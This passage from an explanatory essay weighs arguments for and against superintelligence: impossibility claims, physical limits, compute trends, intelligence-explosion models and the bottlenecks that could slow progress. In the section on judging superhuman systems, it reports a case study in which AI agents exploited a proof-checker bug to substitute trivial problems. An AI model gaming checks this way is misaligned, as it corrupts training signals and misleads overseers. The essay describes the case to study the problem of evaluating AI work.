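None of these advantages supports the claim that machines can match human intelligence. A calculator is fast, and anyone can copy its program, but running it faster or making more copies will never turn it into a general intelligence.

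Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so in his terms a human-level system that runs a thousand times faster is still at the human level. Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence. This difference matters less when the system is compared with a group of people. For example, 20,000 copies of an expert-level model, each working at ten times human speed, would put in 200,000 person-years of work in one year, as much as the DeepMind group's hypothetical team of 20,000 experts would in ten years.

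Identical copies of an AI system that work as many hours as 20,000 people may not match their results, because the copies are likely to share the same blind spots, whereas people with different training can catch one another's mistakes. Pooled experience also has limits. Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's decisions can leave out information that a learner needs about cause and effect.

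Brains may also have some advantages over machines. Analogue computation, which works with continuous physical quantities instead of digits, could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people think in useful abstractions partly because they can pass on only a few words a second, so they have to work out what matters. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to do this. Training on human writing seems to give models many human abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

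### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny the equivalence premise. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they answer their critics and restate the argument. They also criticise benchmark scores as evidence of general ability, though they accept that flawed benchmarks would not prove their own thesis.

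Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers run algorithms, and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model. A human being is a complex system. It constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, its parts affect one another in changing ways, and it has no fixed set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes. If so, no program can reproduce the behaviour they generate. Faster computers would not help, because they would still lack an adequate model to run.

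The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll once each.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble they take from Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two multipliers is 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once ends up with $90, whichever comes first. The typical growth factor is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or about 0.95, a loss of about 5% a round.

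| Result of two rounds | Probability | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 1/4 | $225 |
| One win, one loss | 1/2 | $90 |
| Two losses | 1/4 | $36 |
| Average over all players | | $110.25 |

The average player is ahead after two rounds, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000, while the median player has 52 cents, because a few players win enormous amounts. The average is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to any particular player.

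Machine learning algorithms reduce their errors on past data, but the usual guarantees of future performance apply only if later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so training data can never represent them adequately. The practical problem is distribution shift, which also made the small case-count model fail when Omicron arrived.

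That problem is real, but the gamble does not show that non-ergodic processes cannot be modelled, because it is non-ergodic itself and one line of arithmetic describes it completely. A model that learned the rule from a few hundred rounds could give the correct odds for any number of later rounds. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they think lack the necessary regularity. The argument then depends on how much regularity human behaviour has, which non-ergodicity alone does not determine.

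The theory of ideal learning does not require ergodicity either. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, can learn in any computable environment, including ones whose statistics keep changing. This shows that learning in a non-ergodic environment is logically possible, but not that a practical machine would cope, since nobody can build AIXI.

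### Impossible in principle or only in practice?

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they have to explain why a computer could not simulate the physics of a brain. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation would in any case need a starting description of about 10^26 interacting particles and the brain's surroundings, which nobody could fully measure.

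They are probably right about the measurement. But they also say that the brain's dynamics would be computable if someone knew them, and that simulation in principle is compatible with their view. They claim that people can never obtain the model, which is weaker than a proof that no such machine could exist.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023) writes that Landgrebe and Smith's claim that mathematics "cannot" model complex systems may mean that no known mathematics can do so, or that no mathematics ever could. Alan Turing proved an impossibility of the second kind when he showed that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in Landgrebe and Smith's book. They rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support their claim that the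 necessary mathematics will never arrive.

They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through a non-ergodic process, and so could not predict an open environment. But a living person also follows only one path and is still intelligent, so it is hard to see why following one path should disqualify the simulation.

### Must a machine model a brain to outperform it?

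Being unable to model a brain would rule out AI only if there were no other way to build it. Landgrebe and Smith's book claims there is no other way, which is the weakest part of their case. Stockfish beats every human chess player without simulating a human brain. Rapaport argues that AI researchers want to get results within the human range by whatever method works, and that a partial model may be enough. For instance, a self-driving car could cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers without predicting traffic perfectly.

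People also build things they cannot model. *AI without Fear*, Saba's review of the book, gives the example of a program that rewrites its own behaviour while it runs. No general mathematical model can predict what such programs will do, but people can still write and run them. Evolution is a larger example, because it produced brains without any model.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, distinguishes two easily confused arguments, one about coping with a complex world and the other about copying the brain.

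Simon questions whether people cope as well as the argument requires. Nobody copes with a hurricane by understanding it completely, and the best tools people have for coping with one are imperfect computer models. If those models are good enough for people, they should be good enough for machines; otherwise, people do not cope either.

He points out that reproducing a particular thing is much harder than making another thing of the same type. Meteorologists may never predict to the minute when a given storm will reach land, but they can simulate storms that behave like typical hurricanes. Similarly, perhaps nobody could copy your brain in enough detail to predict your next sentence. That would be a problem for uploading minds to computers, but it would not prevent someone from building a different system with human-level intelligence.

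Landgrebe and Smith could still argue that even a machine that doesn't copy the brain needs the brain's kind of complexity to be intelligent. Simon replies that digital systems can have much of that complexity too. For example, a neural network's weights keep changing during training and can get stuck in different places depending on their starting values, which makes the process non-ergodic.

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation. They make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training data. A recent result in mathematics counts against this. Genewein and colleagues mention that an AI produced a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. The proof could not have been in the model's training data, because no proof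 existed before.

Mathematics is a rather special case, though, because proofs have fixed rules. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith accepted that machine learning can outperform people in confined settings where rules determine everything, but denied that it could discover the rules of an activity in an open environment. A hospital during an outbreak has no such fixed rules. Success in mathematics is therefore compatible with the narrower version of the book's claim, that machines would stay behind people in unpredictable surroundings. That version is about how far AI will get, and experiments can settle it better than theorems about ergodicity.

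### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) challenges the equivalence premise differently. It accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human-like abilities exists in theory. But it argues that nobody could find that program through machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

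The claim uses a standard idea from computer science called tractability. A problem is tractable if the work needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If solving a problem of size *n* takes *n*³ steps, then size 100 takes a million steps. If it takes 2^*n* steps, size 100 takes about 10^30, which would keep a computer running at a billion steps a second busy for roughly 40 trillion years. Problems that require this kind of exponential work are intractable, and a somewhat faster computer hardly helps.

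Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them, all free of errors. She can use any learning method that exists or ever will, though real limits on time still apply. Her task is to find a program, no bigger than her computer can store, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

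Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *A*(*s*) is what the program does in it, and *B_s* is the set of things a person might do in it. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The small margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like. A program choosing at random would succeed 1% of the time. With a margin of 1/*n*² and *n* = 100, the program would need to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia would not have to succeed every time either.

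The proof shows that meeting this very low standard would solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input to that problem is a set of labelled examples, with a promise that either a small, efficient program can predict every label correctly or no program of that size can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. Hirahara had already shown that telling these two cases apart is intractable.

Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that always met her standard. She could run it several times on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples and test the resulting programs on new ones. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, a perfect program almost certainly does not exist. Her method would quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution, so no such method can exist.

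Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that may look human-like in casual tests but go wrong in a vast number of situations. They also reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) identifies a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. The proof therefore needs a method that can learn all such patterns, whereas Dr. Ingenia needs to learn only one, the pattern of human behaviour.

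Some patterns are practically impossible to learn. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples do not help anyone guess the next output. Human behaviour is much more orderly: people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A learning method could therefore fail completely on hash outputs and still learn to predict human behaviour well.

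Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those pictures, which machines learned to do years ago. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

A problem that is intractable in its hardest cases may still be solvable in a particular case. Scheduling is intractable in general, yet schools produce timetables every year because real timetables are rarely the hardest ones. To repair the proof, one would have to describe human behaviour mathematically, show that learning this particular pattern is intractable, and account for inductive biases, the built-in preferences that make a learning method suit some data better than others. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved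 that learning human behaviour is tractable. It might turn out to be too hard, but the theorem does not establish that.

Children offer some evidence that the task is not hopeless. According to *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, cognitive scientists generally assume that human thinking has to work within realistic limits of time and resources. Children learn to behave like the people around them within those limits and from a modest number of examples. But they start with biases that evolution took a very long time to produce, so their success does not show that engineers will quickly find equally good ones.

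Another reason the theorem matters less for ASI than for psychology is that it counts a behaviour as correct only if a person might have done it. By that standard, a chess engine that plays a winning move no human would consider gets the position wrong. Superintelligence requires machines to outperform people, which they can do without being much like them.

### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments comes from logic. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any set of formal rules that is consistent (never leads to a contradiction) and rich enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He constructed a sentence that in effect reads, "These rules cannot prove this sentence." If the rules proved it, they would be proving something false. Consistent rules therefore cannot prove it, so it is true.

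J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows people are superior to any machine. A computer follows formal rules, so there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove, but a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. Because this applies to every machine, Lucas concluded that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind. Roger Penrose later developed a similar argument and suggested that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

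The usual reply to Lucas is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a machine that follows the rules can prove this too. To do better than the machine, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent. This may be possible for a simple system, but Lucas's argument needs it for a system complicated enough to match a whole human mind. Even experts misjudge much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of rules for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

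People also seem to have blind spots of the same kind. Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everyone else can see that it is true, and nobody considers him less intelligent for it. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a paper about the logical limits of language models, accepts that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if it works as a finite formal system. Lucas would deny that it works that way, but he cannot assume this, because his argument was supposed to prove it.

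Gödel tried to apply his theorem to the human mind. According to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), his attempt fails because it does not apply to the thinking of actual people and is not rigorous enough to be conclusive.

Chalmers adds a reply that works even if Penrose is right about the brain. Chalmers's argument does not require AI to run on an ordinary computer, which is the only kind of machine Penrose's view would rule out. If brains get their abilities from unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build devices that use the same processes.

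A machine that cannot prove its own Gödel sentence could still outperform people at everything they care about, because such sentences play no part in work like diagnosing patients, designing drugs or writing novels.

### The limits that bind any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would apply even to ASI. Some come from physics. No signal travels faster than light, erasing information uses a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a limited amount of information.

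Human brains operate far below some of these limits. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, while light travels about three million times faster. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, run on food and grow from a single cell, restrictions that don't apply to a data centre. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of possible intelligence.

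Organisations provide more direct evidence. A large research team can solve problems that its most brilliant member could not solve alone, so abilities beyond those of any one person are physically possible. This does not prove that a machine could outperform the team.

Computational complexity is another limit. A delivery driver who has to visit 20 towns and return home can choose among more than a million trillion routes. With more towns, checking every route soon becomes impossible for any computer, but a good route is usually enough. No person or machine can find perfect answers to the hardest problems, but one solver can still find much better approximate answers than another, just as chess engines beat people without having solved chess.

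Incomplete observation can be harder to overcome. In a chaotic system where small errors double every day, measuring twice as accurately extends a useful forecast by only one day, and measuring a thousand times as accurately extends it by about ten. A superintelligence would face the same limit, so its advantage over a good human forecaster might be small. The spread of an epidemic also depends on events that nobody has observed yet.

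Experiments take time as well. Suppose a vaccine project needs four months of analysis and planning and a trial that lasts six months. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster would reduce the four months to about three hours, but the project would still take six months, making it less than twice as fast overall. The machine might save more time by choosing a better vaccine at the start and avoiding a failed trial, though it could not make people's immune systems respond sooner.

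This is a problem for the DeepMind group's own standard, under which an ASI should need perhaps a tenth of the time that experts do. If a question depends on watching patients for ten years, an ASI could not answer it in one year, however intelligent it was, unless a simulation could replace the patients. The standard covers "virtually all" tasks, so it may allow for such exceptions.

How far a machine could surpass people therefore depends on the task. In noughts and crosses it could not surpass them at all, because a careful person already plays perfectly. In long-range forecasting of chaotic systems, it may be able to do only slightly better. In mathematics, programming and the design of molecules, people make many mistakes and can examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so a machine could be far better without nearing any physical or logical limit. Genewein and colleagues think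 AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They also warn that the known limits are too general to show whether an ASI could achieve a particular goal, such as a cure for ageing.

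## How might superintelligence be reached, and what could stop progress?

Nothing yet known rules out ASI. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to it from human-level AI (AGI): adding computing power and data, inventing new methods, organising large groups of agents, and having AI do the research that produces better AI (recursive self-improvement). Developers can follow several routes at once, and progress on one can speed up the others. But all four start from AGI, and Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods for building AI will not reach AGI without additions.

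### More computing power and data

AI has improved over the past decade largely because developers trained bigger models on more data with more computing power, or "compute". Genewein and colleagues summarise the trend as growth in effective compute, which counts how well developers use their machines as well as how many they have. They multiply three yearly growth factors:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

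Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, and spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5. Algorithms also become about 3 times as efficient each year, so developers need only about a third as much computing to reach the same performance.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing this year and $250 million next year. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much next year, the company gets 3.75 times as many calculations. Better algorithms make each calculation worth three of this year's, which brings the total to 11.25 times this year's. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10.

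The hardware figure is the most certain of the three because it rests on six decades of data. The efficiency figure comes partly from image recognition, where researchers tracked how much computing it took to match a well-known system from 2012. A later estimate for modern models is about 6. The spending figure depends on investors and cannot hold for long. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. If that spending grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach $3.2 trillion in 2029.

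| Assumption | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 11.25 | 180,000 times | 32 billion times |
| Efficiency improves 6 times a year | 22.5 | 5.8 million times | 33 trillion times |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 | 1,800 times | 3.4 million times |
| Efficiency stops improving | 3.75 | 740 times | 550,000 times |

Small differences in a yearly factor compound into very large ones over a decade, so the ten-year column is better for comparing assumptions than for making predictions. Even the lower rows would matter a great deal. If the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls to a quarter each year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost a little under $1,000 in ten years.

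It is unclear how much more intelligent the extra compute would make AI. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reserves. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If AI in general follows this pattern, increasing compute tenfold every year would improve performance by the same amount each year, so progress would be steady rather than explosive. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities will grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between. They also note that giving a current model more time to compute its answer helps only until performance plateaus, which happens fairly soon.

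### New methods

Today's models stop learning when their training ends, because their weights are then fixed. If staff tell a hospital's AI assistant about a new ward procedure on Monday, it can use that information on Tuesday only if other software has saved it and supplies it again. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, named it in September 2025 as one of the critical things AI lacked, according to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*. Genewein and colleagues still list it as a practical limitation in 2026, along with robust planning and tasks that require a model to work with a very large amount of material at once.

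Notes and searchable memories may be enough, or the fix may require a different kind of system. Genewein and colleagues call changes like adding notes and memories an evolution of the current approach, and expect some evolutions to be necessary for AGI. The approach is already changing. Over the past year or so, training on artificial tasks with rewards has begun to use as much compute as the original text prediction, and sometimes more. A paradigm shift, such as computing with chips that imitate nerve cells, is nearly impossible to forecast. Projections based on compute leave out such shifts, though one could make the projections far too high or far too low.

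### Large groups of agents

Even if individual models level off near human ability, an organisation of a million of them might still be superintelligent. Human companies need layers of managers partly because people can exchange only a limited amount of information. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Agents might also coordinate through markets, with prices and auctions directing work to whichever system does it best.

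Nobody yet knows how a group's performance grows with its size. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having specialists who know different things. Current AI groups get most of their advantage from parallel work, because their "specialists" are often the same model given different instructions.

In an online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), a co-author and a reader disagreed about how much copies of a single researcher would add to a laboratory's work. The co-author imagined copying Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. He argued that the copies would contribute about as much as new recruits, since a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader answered that a company made up entirely of Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory". Models of self-improvement often assume, in line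 with the co-author's view, that twice as many copies supply twice as much research labour.

### Self-improvement in a simple model

AI can improve AI by writing better training code or designing better chips. It can also produce proofs, software and worked solutions for the next model to learn from, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from its own games. Groups of agents can divide their work and use the resources they save to run more agents.

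Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a standard mathematical model of the loop. It avoids the problem of measuring intelligence by letting *A* stand for the efficiency of AI researchers, meaning how much research labour a fixed stock of computers can supply. If AI does all the research, then:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ−β)

Here *k* is a constant, and λ (lambda) measures the gain from more research effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. At lower values, the pace less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as *A* rises. More efficient AI speeds progress by supplying more researchers, but it also slows progress by leaving them harder problems. The sign of λ − β determines which effect is larger.

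If λ − β = 0.2, the growth rate rises by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2) whenever *A* doubles, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If λ − β = −0.2, each takes 1.15 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
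| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| Time for all ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024 in every column. In the first column, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, which mathematicians call a singularity.

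Ord thinks a true singularity is harder to reach than such equations suggest, because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, someone or something has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before the next round can begin. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, however large the gain from each round. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more. In the first column, the eleventh doubling takes exactly three months, so with rounds that long, each would have to more than double efficiency for progress to accelerate further. Growth could still be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity.

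Ord also points out that this model covers only an efficiency explosion, in which AI might supply far more research labour of the present quality. Systems that also became more intelligent could do better, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound, but nobody has a good model of the gains from greater intelligence.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the growth rates that would have to follow. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such claims need exceptionally good evidence and that their supporters have not provided it.

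Ideas usually get harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort enormously as productivity per unit of effort fell eighteenfold. Harris writes in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, that Bostrom treated this doubling as the product of roughly constant effort and so made self-improvement look much easier than it is.

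A single step that AI cannot speed up can also hold back a whole process. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Physical limits and shortages will slow growth too. Thorstad compares AI with world population, which grew rapidly in the twentieth century. A 1960 model projected from that growth that the number of people would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed.

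Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped produce the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but did not invent computers.

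### Replies from Davidson and others

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson answer recent philosophical critics by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. A period of fast progress could be dangerous well before machines were thousands of times more intelligent than people. They also offer evidence that strong growth is plausible, which addresses Thorstad's main objection more directly.

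That evidence concerns *r*, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the simple model, *r* equals λ/β, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill alongside a new one.

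| Estimate | Basis | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

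Most of the central values of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if AI took over all AI research, *r* stayed at the more favourable values of about 1.2 to 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. Davidson co-wrote the paper, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

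It is a strong assumption that *r* stays constant. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too, because estimates from past research cannot show that returns will hold up as AI advances far beyond the systems in the data. Still, these estimates are considerably better evidence than an anecdote about Turing. They focus the dispute on a quantity that people can measure, and they make it hard to dismiss an intelligence explosion as a mere extrapolation of exponential curves.

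The research effort required to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about 7% a year. Human researchers take years to train, but a company can start more copies of an AI researcher as soon as it has the computers. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, if effective compute grows tenfold each year, a company could run 18 times as many copies at the same cost after little more than a year. Thorstad is right that harder problems stay hard whoever works on them, but the number of AI researchers could grow fast enough to outpace a modest yearly increase in difficulty, at least for a while.

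Tadepalli's model accounts for research tasks that are hard to automate. In the model, an intelligence explosion requires fast enough improvement in both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of such work that each computer supplies. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up the research. If only capability improves, progress is limited because the same computers have to cover more tasks.

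Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion. The capability estimate relies on measurements of how long a task AI can complete, a length that has been rising quickly. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible limits, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, so better measurements of efficiency would help most to settle the question. The model leaves out any shortage of computers for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both returns exceeded 1.

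### What the AI companies report

Chan and colleagues collect figures on how far AI research has been automated. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with no more than broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. There were still clear gaps. For example, GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably getting close.

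Research does not necessarily speed up in proportion to these percentages. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, having AI write all of their code would make the next model arrive only a little sooner.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, made a stronger claim in late November, telling the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the abilities of Google's models, according to Mathur. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect and did not show that Gemini could develop its successor alone. Kavukcuoglu can see internal data, but he also has an interest in presenting Google as ahead. His remarks are good evidence that the loop exists but poor evidence of how strong it is. They don't show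 whether *r* is above 1, because AI can speed up research substantially even when each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

### Data, money and experiments

Developers may run short of good text for training models. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. Training models naively on text from earlier models can make the new models worse. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works better, because the model produces its own attempts to learn from. Checking an answer takes seconds in mathematics and programming, but in biology it may require a laboratory experiment that takes months and gives an ambiguous result. A data shortage could therefore slow some abilities much more than others.

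A shortage of hardware can slow AI progress even when companies have money to spend. In January 2026, Hassabis said that shortages of memory chips were limiting how fast AI could scale up, and that he expected something else to run short after that (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Companies also have to divide their computers between training new models and serving customers. Commercial pressure has made them more secretive about research, which slows the spread of ideas. But profits from AI help fund further investment, so cost is unlikely to stop progress suddenly as long as customers keep paying.

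Automated researchers need computers for their experiments too. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it at full scale is expensive. Chan and colleagues say the limited data available point against a software-driven explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. This obstacle largely disappears if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The published evidence does not settle whether they can, and I would be cautious about any forecast that ignores the question.

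### Judging systems that are better than people

Training an AI requires a way to tell good work from bad. People can mark a student's essay, but they may be unable to judge a research plan that is better than anything they could write. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think self-improvement might stall or degenerate unless it is solved.

Automatic marking scales well, but capable systems find its weaknesses. In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Training on those scores would have rewarded cheating. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think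 these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters.

This suggests that AI can help to supervise AI, though a group of supervisors might also be persuaded. The problem is less severe where a reliable check exists, as it does for many proofs and computer programs. It is worst for broad abilities such as judgement, which are what separate ASI from a very good specialist.

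### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind group, has proposed a more fundamental obstacle, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mainly from human writing, so they inherit concepts such as force and causality that people worked out over centuries. They may be very good at recombining those concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations.

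Genewein and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models receive, but the only scientific knowledge in that text dates from before Newton. The model would know nothing of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. The researchers think such a model is very unlikely to be able to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. If so, current models may be progressing rapidly because they are mastering what people already know, and their progress could slow once they reach the limits of that knowledge.

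The example is somewhat persuasive, but it relies on intuition about how an experiment would turn out. The test is also demanding, since no human scholar locked in a library of pre-Newtonian books would have arrived at general relativity either. That took more than two centuries and many generations of scientists with telescopes and laboratories. A fair comparison would give the model instruments and let it publish its findings for later models to use. The model might still fail, but the cause would then be clearer.

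Even a model that could invent concepts would have to test them in experiments, which it could not speed up any more than it could a vaccine trial. An inability to invent concepts would be less of an obstacle to reaching superintelligence through a group of systems. A million systems that used only human concepts, but worked much faster than people and never forgot anything, might still outperform any human organisation at most tasks.

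### Deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could also decide to stop. The bill from Sanders and Casar would do this by law, and Ord lists milder measures, such as limiting how much capability may rise in a month or requiring pauses when systems reach set levels. A serious accident could quickly make such rules popular. Hassabis told Albergotti that slower progress "may be a good thing", because society has a lot to sort out before AGI arrives.

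Competition discourages countries from stopping AI development, since a country that stops alone may fall behind its rivals in wealth and military power. Developers can also move to places with weaker rules. Genewein and colleagues consider effective global coordination hard to achieve and perhaps unrealistic. Enforcement would be difficult even within one country, because companies use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules do not adequately cover this use, so a government might not notice an intelligence explosion until it was well under way. They want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their algorithms are improving.

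### When might it happen?

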